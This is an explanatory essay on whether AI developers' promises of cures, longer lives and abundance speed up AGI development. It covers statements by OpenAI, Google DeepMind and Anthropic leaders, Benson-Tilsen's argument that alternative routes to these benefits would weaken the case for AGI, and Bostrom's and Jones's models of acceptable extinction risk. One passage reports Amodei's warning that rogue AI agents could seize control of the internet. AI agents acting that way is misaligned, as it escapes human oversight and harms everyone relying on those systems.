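# Whether promises about the benefits of AGI affect how fast it is built

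## The promised benefits and the people who act on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). The main reason they give in public is that AGI would cure diseases, lengthen lives, speed up science and make the world much richer. Leaders of the same companies also say that AGI could be extremely dangerous. Some of those who fear the dangers think the promised benefits make people build AGI faster than they otherwise would, and argue that a believable way to get the cures and the wealth without AGI would slow the work. Others answer that money, status, power and rivalry drive the work, and that the builders would find another excuse if they lost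 this one.

The dispute is about the pace of capability research, which is work that makes AI systems more able, as distinct from work that makes them safer. Pace means how fast AI capability advances. Observers can judge it by the research's inputs (people, money, computer chips) or its outputs (what the new systems can do). The two may not move together, since a company can double its spending and get only a small improvement. As an example of inputs, Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing.

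The pace of AGI development matters because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would act as if the risks of AGI were existential, while noting that some people in the field think they are fictitious. It described the first AGI as one point on a continuum, with superintelligence further along. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and OpenAI warned that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do grievous harm to the world.

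People in the field disagree about what counts as AGI, and so about whether it already exists. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis says AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, including original thought. He has proposed testing a system by giving it only the science that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at Einstein's papers of 1905. In an October 2026 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, he said AGI by that standard was two to three years away, according to 程 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that he personally believed his company had reached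 AGI, according to Fried. Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the word had become a marketing term. The pace of development still matters despite this disagreement, because the companies are still building more capable systems and the large promises, such as a doubled lifespan, have not been met under any definition.

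### What the developers say AGI is for

A benefit narrative is a public account of the good AGI would do, offered as a reason to build it. Each of the three companies has a different one.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Charter says much more about how widely to spread the benefits than about what they are. The 2023 statement listed some of them: greater abundance, a faster-growing world economy, new scientific knowledge, and help for everyone with almost any mental task. OpenAI argued that because the upside is so great, it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. A good way to get abundance and science without AGI would weaken the claim that stopping is undesirable. It would do much less to weaken the claim that stopping is impossible, which depends on how many people want to build AGI and whether anyone can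 prevent them.

The company's plan for 2026 is more concrete. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out three goals for the company (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They want to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy by speeding up science and productivity, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They take electricity as their model and credit it with a good part of the rise in American lifespans and incomes over the twentieth century. They reject automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous.

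Google DeepMind similarly describes its purpose as advancing science, transforming work and improving billions of lives. Hassabis expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He lists faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy and new materials, and beyond them an "era of abundance" in which resources no longer limit human progress. The company also gives a platform to people who think about such futures professionally. Cave (2026), a Cambridge academic, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia.

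The most detailed account of the promised benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It covers five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", by which he means something stronger than most definitions of AGI require. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. It would run in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

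In his argument about medicine, Amodei claims that more than half of progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, about one a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei takes this as evidence that progress is limited more by talent than by money or laboratory time, so he thinks millions of AI biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This leads to his best-known estimate, that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological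 progress into 5 to 10.

From there he predicts that nearly all natural infectious diseases will be preventable or treatable, cancer deaths will fall by 95% or more, Alzheimer's disease will be preventable, and people will live to about 150. Amodei, who used to work in biology, says that he had no rigorous method for making these guesses and that the details will almost certainly prove wrong. The argument depends on AI doing a biologist's whole job, including choosing and running experiments. He contrasts this with AI that only analyses data, and calls AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Anyone who thinks that narrow tools could produce the same cures would reject this step of his argument.

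Amodei had mostly avoided writing about the benefits of AI because, he wrote, AI companies that talk them up can sound like propagandists. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought that fear does not motivate people enough and that they need something to fight for. Yet the same essay describes the basic development of AI as close to inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. If he is right about the market, his account of the benefits can have done little to change the pace of development.

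His later writing gives less space to the benefits. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the five areas in one sentence before turning to the risks. In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which opens with him attributing his twelve years of work on AI to a belief that it could bring dramatic improvements (reprinted in Mark, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He then calls for a slowdown. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he warned that large numbers of rogue AI agents could take control of the internet, possibly within six months.

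Science and economic growth appear in all three companies' accounts. Medicine is central for Hassabis and Amodei but more marginal for OpenAI, whose 2026 plan mentions help with a medical bill alongside discoveries. Only Amodei gives a figure for how much longer people might live. These differences affect how much of each promise could be met without AGI. A plan that produced cures without AGI would deliver many of the benefits in Amodei's 2024 essay, but it could not provide a personal AGI for everyone on Earth.

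The promise of a benefit is also a weaker argument for building AGI quickly than for building it at all, because it supports speed only if delay is harmful, as it is for a patient who dies before the cure arrives. The leaders of all three companies now promise benefits while expressing some willingness to slow down. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, and Hassabis proposes an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

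### Motive and justification

A motive is what actually moves a person or organisation to do the work, and a justification is the reason they give others for doing it. The two can be the same, and when they differ, the person or organisation is not necessarily being dishonest.

Hassabis is a convenient example because he has talked openly about both the promised benefits of AGI and his personal reasons for working on it. In his July 2026 essay, he says he has spent his life on AGI because he believed it would be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented, and he points to drugs, energy and abundance. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) includes a more personal story. Hassabis tells James Manyika, a Google executive, that he came to AI because as a child he was obsessed with the biggest questions about reality, such as what time and gravity are and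 how it all fits with quantum physics. He saw AI as the best tool for answering them. If someone else cured the major diseases by other means next year, the public case for AGI would lose one of its best arguments, but his questions about time and gravity would still be unanswered.

This interview was also a public statement, made for a scholarly audience that likes curiosity, so it doesn't settle what motivates Hassabis. But it shows that one person can hold two reasons that the same news would affect very differently. He was also frank in the *Wall Street Journal* interview, where, as 程 reports it, he said that the most effective way to get ordinary people to accept AI is to have it cure serious diseases.

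Developers also cite competition as a force, alongside curiosity and the promised benefits. Hassabis describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race that he says fuels rapid progress. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Competition can set a company's pace even if the company sincerely wants the cures.

### Whose choices set the pace

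Researchers, investors and governments largely determine how fast AGI is built, and promises about its benefits could affect each group differently. These promises could affect whether researchers are willing to take a job in capability research, or to stay in one once they start to worry about the risks.

For investors, the promised benefits could make the eventual market look larger, or give them reasons other than profit to make an unusual investment. OpenAI has linked its mission to fundraising from early on. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, restated the goal of benefiting all of humanity in the same paragraph that announced a new legal structure, which the company had created particularly to raise more capital. The post shows that the company used the mission to explain its need for money, but not whether the mission persuaded anyone to provide it.

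Promises about AGI's benefits could influence whether governments support or restrict its development. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists prosperity among the principles that guide the company's dealings with governments, and describes the aim as a future in which everyone can have an excellent life.

Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems that do AI research to become the main influence on the pace of progress within a few years. They think such systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. If they are right, researchers' personal reasons will matter less over time, and the reasons of those who pay for or regulate the computers will matter more.

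For now people still choose to do this work, and their reasons vary widely. The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen listed plausible reasons why someone would put much of their energy into trying to make AGI, and readers' suggestions brought the list to about forty entries. Many are ordinary reasons, such as needing a job, earning a good salary, enjoying the problem, liking the other people who work on it, and wanting the prestige of having helped make AGI. Others concern power and rivalry. People may want to rule over others, to beat another company or country or protect themselves from one, or to have a say if somebody is going to build AGI anyway. Some reasons are intimate, such as the wish to live forever, to bring back a dead relative, or to make a new mind as one might have a child. A few are hostile, including the wish to annoy people who object. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that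 some managers may tell their staff to pursue AGI because it makes a good pitch to investors.

Only a handful of the entries are about the public good. They include helping people and solving their problems, spreading access to AGI so that nobody dominates, and bringing about a future without scarcity. The last was added after a reader proposed it and said it was the reason they heard most often.

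The list gives possible reasons and is not based on a survey. One common reason could move more people than thirty rare ones, so the number of entries is a poor guide to their weight. Benson-Tilsen would weight each reason by how much the people who hold it have contributed to progress towards AGI. He suspects that wanting to look cool may be common, but that curiosity matters more among those who advance the field. He also asks which of these needs could be met without AGI research, such as by paying very capable people to stay away from it or offering them another problem that is just as absorbing or does as much good. The answer will differ from person to person. A researcher who wants cures might be satisfied if they came from other work, and a curious one might be satisfied by a deep enough puzzle, but neither would do much to satisfy someone who wants to reach AGI before a competitor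 does.

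## The argument that another route to the benefits would weaken the case

A researcher who works on AGI to find cures has less reason to continue if the cures are coming from somewhere else. Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, built an argument on this idea in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, which means using biology or technology to raise human intelligence. He works on HIA himself, and he wrote the essay for people who worried that a smarter population would produce more AGI researchers. He returned to the argument in a 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, a group of techniques that let parents influence the genes they pass on to their children.

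By AGI, Benson-Tilsen means something stronger than AI that can do most intellectual work. He means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after someone built it, and he doubts that anyone has built one yet. He expects it to kill everyone, so he thinks the promise of cures is already a bad reason to build it. But he also thinks it is the main reason people give, and his argument concerns what would happen if they could no longer give it:

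1. The main reason people state for building AGI is that it would bring abundance, including cures, longer lives, cheap housing and food, new science, and more art and software.
2. A credible plan could bring that abundance by another route, without the existential risk.
3. Fewer people would then want AGI.
4. People who want AGI for other reasons would find it harder to defend building it.

The usual case for AGI is that human ingenuity has produced much of what people value, so a more ingenious machine would produce more of it. Benson-Tilsen accepts the premise but proposes millions of human geniuses instead of a machine. If they were already curing cancer and ageing, he argues, nobody would need to gamble on AGI.

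The argument also applies to other routes. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) makes a similar case for research on ageing. He is executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which funds such research. He hypothesises that people tolerate more risk from AI when they see no other hope of escaping death from ageing, and that credible progress on ageing would make them less willing to accept that risk.

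### Losing the motive and losing the excuse

The claim that fewer people would want AGI depends on why they want it. Someone who wants AGI for the cures will compare what it offers with what they could get without it. If other people are on course to cure cancer, AGI adds only what it could do sooner or better, and the danger is as great as before. A slower route could therefore change this person's mind, but only if they see some danger in AGI, since someone who thinks the risk is zero would accept even a small gain.

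The argument has a gap because its first premise is about the reasons people state, while any change in what they want depends on their actual motives. If a researcher talks about cures but works for the salary, a cure from elsewhere will not make the job less attractive. In the discussion under the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he didn't feel very grounded in what people tell themselves or each other about why they are building AGI.

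The claim about public justification avoids this problem, because it could be true even if every researcher were selfish. A laboratory head who wants only fame still needs investors, recruits and a government that allows the work, and some of those people may care about cures. If the cures are already on their way by another route, a legislator has less reason to accept the danger. Hassabis's remark about winning public acceptance through cures suggests that he values this kind of support.

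How much the head of the laboratory loses depends on how persuasive the next-best argument is. If the legislator finds national security just as persuasive as cures, the laboratory will lose very little when the argument about cures fails. The effect is largest where the promised benefits persuade people whom no other reason would.

Supporters of longevity research may be one such group. *Alex P's Shortform* reports that people in longevity circles very commonly expect AI to cure ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. Alex P thinks even tangible progress on ageing would make them less resistant to slowing AI down. This is one person's impression of an unusual community, but it describes how the argument could work without any AI researcher changing jobs.

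### Why people must believe in the plan now

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks for a "credible, workable plan". A workable plan would eventually deliver the benefits, and a credible plan is one people already believe in. The difference matters because children born through reprogenetics would need at least 15 to 20 years to grow up before they could contribute to science, whereas Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years.

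A plan can change decisions before it delivers anything. A town short of water may drop plans for a risky dam once a pipeline has funding, years before any water arrives. Similarly, a slower route to the same benefits could weaken the case for AGI as soon as enough people expected that route to succeed. But a plan nobody believed in would not affect the pace of AGI research in the meantime, even if it would have worked.

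Wood wants to use an experiment on mice to create this kind of belief. He describes people who have given up on ordinary biology because decades of research have produced so little. They point out that no one has reached 120 this century, and that calorie restriction, known since the 1930s, is still the best way to extend the lives of normal middle-aged laboratory mice. They conclude that superintelligence is the most reliable way to solve ageing, and some may count every day of delay as about 100,000 more deaths.

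Wood's foundation plans to give a combination of eight treatments to ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months. The eventual aim is to at least double the time they have left, a target that an earlier trial of four treatments did not reach. In his illustrative timetable, affordable treatments for people would arrive by 2035. But he argues that strong results in mice, even short of the target, would be enough to refute the claim that ageing is intractable without superintelligence. His only evidence that such results would change anyone's mind about AI is that he has often heard people use this claim to justify the rush. His essay also asks readers to donate to the foundation.

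Another kind of plan would make waiting for cures less harmful without supplying any itself. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston proposes preserving the brains of dying people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to a summary by the Cryonics Society, he argues that this would make society less inclined to rush towards risky AI for the sake of quick cures. In surveys he cites, the median neuroscientist put the chance that a well-preserved brain could still hold memories at 40%, and the median doctor put the chance of eventual revival at 25%. Those odds would leave most patients with a strong reason to want a cure in their lifetime. Even if everyone trusted the method, it would weaken the case for building AGI quickly but not the case for building it at all, because somebody would still have to invent the medicine that revives people.

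People also have to find the plan acceptable. One reader of the *FAQ* brought up eugenics and argued that public hostility was the most serious obstacle to reprogenetics. Benson-Tilsen ranked hostility among the top few obstacles, alongside major technical ones. He distinguishes reprogenetics, in which parents choose for their own children, from eugenics, in which someone in power decides which traits are good. Voters may not accept that distinction, and a politician can't easily ask them to give up AGI for a technology they find repugnant. This is an objection to the second premise, that a credible plan could supply the abundance, and it applies much more to genetic methods than to research on ageing.

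### More slack and more disapproval

Benson-Tilsen also expects abundance in a more intelligent society to give people more slack, meaning spare resources and room to care about others and the long term. He thinks society could then spend more on monitoring AGI development, and governments would have more capacity to negotiate treaties.

He also thinks that slack would change who goes into AI. He suspects that some very clever children leave school bullied, stifled or disillusioned with society, and that some of them later try to build AGI as a result. He doesn't know how common this is, and says it could be 4% or 40%. Others may lack peers and so become drawn to powerful projects that they can pursue without anyone's permission. He speculates that with more peers, they might do science together instead of trying to build an AI to do it.

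His evidence for the benefits of slack is the centuries-long trend towards longer lives, less war and more liberty, which he says could be due to industrial wealth. But the same wealth also pays for the chips and salaries of AI research, so the trend does not show that richer societies are more cautious about new technology. The claim about slack also depends on abundance arriving. A credible plan might change minds next year, but abundance can't fund inspectors or better schools until it exists.

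Benson-Tilsen's other claim, under the heading "Proof by Intimidation", is about disapproval. He writes that an AI researcher can now dismiss warnings from clever people by saying they don't understand AI. That would be harder if a great many people were obviously smarter and better informed about AI than the researcher, and almost all of them said that nobody should build AGI. He thinks researchers would then struggle to keep up their morale and cooperate with one another. He also expects more intelligent research leaders to see the danger for themselves, though he accepts that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

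There is already some evidence against this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, now warns about the technology, and a participant in the FAQ discussion said they would have expected his example to move other researchers. But Hinton is only one person, and Benson-Tilsen is imagining near-unanimity among many people.

A reader of the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, doubted that such near-unanimity would ever happen. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure they later lowered, and observed that almost none of them are trying to do anything about existential risk from AI. If so, intelligence may have little to do with judging which problems matter most. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question that he was still thinking through. He tentatively answered that amplification would still be very valuable, but that it would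 also be important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting.

### How large the effect might be

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen writes that the effect is "presumably not very large", because many of the people advancing AI presumably want money, power, status or other selfish things, and would find another justification. Selfish motives would count against premise 3, because another source of cures wouldn't reduce these people's desire for AGI. Easily finding another justification would count against premise 4, because they could defend their work as easily as before.

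He is unsure of this estimate and finds it hard to put upper or lower bounds on how much a society's hopes and its sense of the long-term future matter. Such hopes could influence which careers a talented student admires, or what an official regards as progress, without showing up as the reason for any particular decision. The effect could therefore be large, but this isn't evidence that it is. Benson-Tilsen has little need to exaggerate it, since his main hope for amplification is that more intelligent people will find a way to make AGI safe or to do without it.

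The argument about ageing has a similar weakness. The post *focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the ai* attributes the AI race to a fear of death, reasoning that people who expect ageing to kill them feel they have nothing to lose. A reader replied that there was no evidence that this fear drives the race, and that humanity shows no inclination to prioritize ageing research anyway. The poster conceded that the theory was speculation, but said evidence would be very hard to get because few people openly admit that they want to live forever.

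This reply questions whether what people say about AGI shows what they want from it. Its remark about priorities is harder to answer, because people who feared ageing enough to gamble on AGI might also be expected to pay for much more research on ageing. The pessimism Wood describes could explain why they don't, if they think the money would be wasted. Wood claims only that urgency about ageing is a "non-trivial contributor" to the rush, alongside profit, geopolitics and prestige.

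### Ways the plan could speed AGI up

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen also lists ways that amplifying human intelligence could make matters worse. He assumes a large gain, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, that is open to everyone. He says that many of the items don't reflect his actual beliefs, but that some give him real pause.

The most obvious danger is that the amplified people join AGI research. Benson-Tilsen expects extra intelligence to help most where progress depends on difficult new ideas, so it would especially speed up the search for new approaches to AI. That search is also hard to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers. Large training runs depend more on money and would benefit less directly from extra intelligence, but the companies behind them can offer amplified people high salaries and status. People are still entering AGI research despite many public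 warnings about the risk, and he thinks amplified children might too.

If that happened, AGI could still arrive sooner even if premises 3 and 4 were both true, because fewer but more capable researchers might make faster progress. He also lists a direct challenge to premise 4, that large financial incentives tend to overpower weak or moderate stigma. Researchers may therefore continue the work even if they find it harder to defend to other people.

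Some readers of the *FAQ* thought this outcome likely. One argued that extra intelligence helps whichever side already has more people, so it would increase the risk if more people are speeding up AGI than working to make it safe. Benson-Tilsen replied that he hadn't fully thought the question through. Another reader said that getting more high-IQ people to think about AGI had been tried before and had accelerated the technology. Benson-Tilsen replied that humanity needs both intelligence and wisdom.

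He gives a more general reply in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that if society turns so many of its cleverest people into AGI researchers, that is itself a central source of the danger, and fixing it will take more brainpower. This may be right in the long run, but the people who might fix the problem would grow up at the same time as the people who might add to it, and the argument gives no reason to think the first group would finish sooner.

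Amplification could also make today's developers hurry. They might fear that amplified people would replace them as leaders of the field or find a way to stop their research. A government might also pursue AGI more urgently if a rival were amplifying its own population and not sharing the technology. This is a problem for premise 3 because anyone who wants to win the race could want AGI more once another route looked promising. Developers would start to hurry early, when they came to believe in the plan, which is also when Benson-Tilsen hopes other people would start to lose interest in AGI.

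Regulators might also fall behind. Explaining the danger to the public and negotiating rules takes legwork and patience more than brilliant ideas, and most people alive today would get little amplification. Benson-Tilsen therefore lists the possibility that research would speed up more than the effort to restrain it, which would undercut his hope that a society with more slack would watch AGI development more closely. He also suggests that amplified people might form a close community, grow overconfident, and persuade the public to let them build AGI. Their prestige would then protect the research, whereas he expects widespread condemnation by clever people to discourage it.

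Most of these dangers are specific to amplifying intelligence. A cancer drug or a treatment for ageing wouldn't create a new generation of gifted AI researchers, so the dangers weaken the general argument for another route less than they weaken Benson-Tilsen's version. But a cancer drug would also provide much less of what people hope to get from AGI. Millions of geniuses could in principle supply everything on his list, from cheap energy to better films, but the same breadth of ability would make them useful to anyone trying to build AGI.

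## How a better alternative changes the risk worth accepting

Someone who wants AGI for the cures and longer lives has reason to accept less risk from it once those benefits are available without it. How much less depends on what AGI would still add. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each built a mathematical model of the risk worth taking for such benefits. Bostrom discusses alternatives only briefly and Jones not at all, but it is easy to add one to either model.

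Although Bostrom is known for his warnings about existential risk, his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great change in medicine everyone now alive will be dead within several decades. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly agree to a dangerous operation, because refusing it is dangerous too. Bostrom doesn't draw a sharp line between AGI and superintelligence, but he expects superintelligence to provide medicine that would cure every disease and restore the old to youthful health.

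Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might be born later, but he leaves that analysis for future work.

### Whether to launch at all

In the simplest version of the model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and keep it there. At that risk, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

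Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40. This is true whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 97%. The general rule is that launching pays if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The yearly risk of death is m₀ without AGI (1/40) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before AGI and q₁ after it. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk. The fraction therefore compares the quality-adjusted years people can expect without AGI with those they can expect after a successful launch. If life after AGI were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise from 97% to 98.6%.

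An alternative route to longer lives reduces the break-even risk, m₀. If ordinary medicine could give people 100 more years instead of 40, and quality of life were the same with or without AGI, m₀ would fall only to about 93%. It would fall to 50% if the alternative gave 700 years, and to zero if it gave the full 1,400.

In this model, even an alternative that gave everyone 60 extra years of life would change the choice only for people who put the chance of catastrophe between 93% and 97%. Someone who thought the chance was 20% would launch with or without that alternative, because 100 years is still far less than 1,400.

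An alternative that covered only medicine might not remove the whole case for AGI, even if it gave people 1,400 years of life. If AGI also made each year twice as good, through wealth or new knowledge, the break-even risk would still be 50%.

A modest alternative lowers the break-even risk more when the promised benefit of AGI is smaller. Bostrom considers a case in which AGI adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. The break-even risk is then 33%, and an alternative that gave people 50 years would halve it to 17%.

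### Why impatience changes the answer

In these figures, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people value later years less, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3%, each year counts about 3% less than the one before it, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing and most of the total value comes from the first century.

Bostrom's equations can account for impatience if the discount rate is added to both m₀ and m₁ in the rule above. A better alternative then has a large effect. If it raises remaining life expectancy without AGI from 40 years to 100, the break-even risk falls from 44% to 23%. The claim that a modest alternative barely changes the break-even risk is therefore true only for people who value distant years as much as next year.

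The alternative also matters more when the choice is about timing. In the next version of Bostrom's model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year, so waiting makes the launch safer. But people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

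The table shows how both results change as the alternative improves. The waiting times assume a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, and every row assumes equal quality of life. Bostrom works out the 97% and the eight months himself, and the other figures follow from his equations.

| Years left without AGI | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | Best time to wait |
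|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 8 months |
| 100 | 93% | 23% | 8.6 years |
| 700 | 50% | 2% | 32 years |
| 1,400 | 0% | 0% | Never launch |

An alternative worth 100 years hardly affects whether a patient person should ever launch AGI, but it adds about eight years to the best delay, because fewer people die during the wait when the death rate is lower. The risk remaining on the best launch date would fall from about 19% to 8%. The effect on timing is more relevant to a dispute about the pace of AGI than the effect on whether to launch.

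### A breakthrough that people can see coming

In a passage on shifting mortality rates, Bostrom writes that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, whether they came from weaker AI, specialized uses of AGI, or medicine developed without AI. The treatments could have this effect before they arrive, because people who foresee them can already expect to live longer without AGI and so could wait longer for it. This supports Benson-Tilsen's emphasis on a plan that people believe in now.

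His example is a society that becomes confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. If mortality also falls by 90%, people face today's death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45, so their total risk is the same as 9.5 years at today's rate. With the model's yearly risk of 2.5%, about 21% of people would die during the wait, compared with 71% without the breakthrough.

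How far the risk would fall over those 50 years depends on how quickly safety research progresses. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 0.1% if research reduced it by 10% a year, but only to about 7% at 2% a year.

Bostrom then tests the idea in a more elaborate model. He uses a 3% discount rate and assumes that life after AGI is twice as good and that each extra year is worth less as lives get longer. The pace of safety progress also changes over time. In one scenario, AGI is already available, and researchers, who can now study the real system, reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months. The rate drops to 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

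With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause in this scenario is 6.3 years. If mortality drops at the start of the pause to the level AGI would achieve, the best pause grows to 18 years. If the discount rate is also cut to 1.5%, it grows to 33.8 years. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The fall in mortality alone doesn't change it, but adding the lower discount rate extends it to 5.1 years.

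Bostrom gives two reasons for these fairly limited effects. First, safety research makes most of its gains early, so further waiting soon adds little safety. Second, at a 3% discount rate, discounting accounts for more of the loss from waiting than mortality does. Each year of delay reduces the value of a successful launch by about 5.5%, of which 2.5 points come from mortality and 3 from discounting. A medical breakthrough that abolished nearly all mortality would still leave a yearly loss of about 3.1%. At a 1.5% discount rate, the same breakthrough would reduce the loss from 4% to 1.6%.

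All these pauses begin after AGI has become possible. Bostrom keeps the date of its arrival fixed in his calculations with lower mortality, so they concern how long to delay using a finished system rather than how quickly to do capability research. Under ordinary mortality, he advises moving quickly towards AGI and slowing down just before deploying it, because a pause does most good when researchers have the actual system to study. A better alternative could therefore justify a longer wait before deployment without justifying slower research now.

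An alternative to AGI that is many years away could even strengthen the case for building AGI quickly. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and he considers a prioritarian ethic, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off. If life extension without AGI were certain to arrive in 20 years, people with less than 20 years to live would miss it. The gap between them and everyone else would be much wider than it is today, so a prioritarian would give more weight to their interest in an early AGI. This matters for reprogenetics, whose benefits would take at least 15 to 20 years to begin.

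### Why longer lives justify more risk than money does

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks a similar question but includes economic growth. Jones imagines a planner who can adopt an AI that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance that everyone dies. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

His answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which he represents with γ (gamma). The larger γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become.

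Jones estimates that a year of life for the average American is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. When γ is 1, the ratio rises slowly, so the planner accepts the risk for longer. In a preliminary version of the model, where the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, the best choice with γ at 1 is to run it for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, even with γ at 1. Jones stresses that he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.

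In the main model, faster growth alone justifies a one-time risk of up to 35% when γ is just above 1, but only 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%. If AI also halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner will accept a risk of 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3.

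Life extension matters so much because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Both are measured as chances of dying, so a planner can trade one directly against the other. The value of extra consumption, by contrast, is limited by how much a person can benefit from it.

An alternative route to longer lives therefore matters much more here than in the simplest version of Bostrom's model. Jones doesn't consider the case where mortality will halve whether or not anyone builds the AI, but his equations cover it, and the last column below gives the result.

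| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings growth only | AI brings growth and halves mortality | AI brings growth, and mortality halves anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 1.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, most of the reason to accept a large risk disappears if there is another way to live longer. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would favour the AI if it were the only way to live to 200, but oppose it if medicine could do the same. Jones's result differs from Bostrom's mainly because the benefit is smaller. In Jones's model, AI doubles lifespan, which an alternative could match, while in Bostrom's, superintelligence gives people 35 times as many years as they now have left. Amodei predicts something close to a doubled lifespan, so the promises developers actually make may be easier for an alternative to match than the one in Bostrom's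 model.

### The replies to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerns the people Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom writes that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's paper does not account for this concern. He finds the omission especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work drew so much attention to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on an impersonal view if they reduce existential risk.

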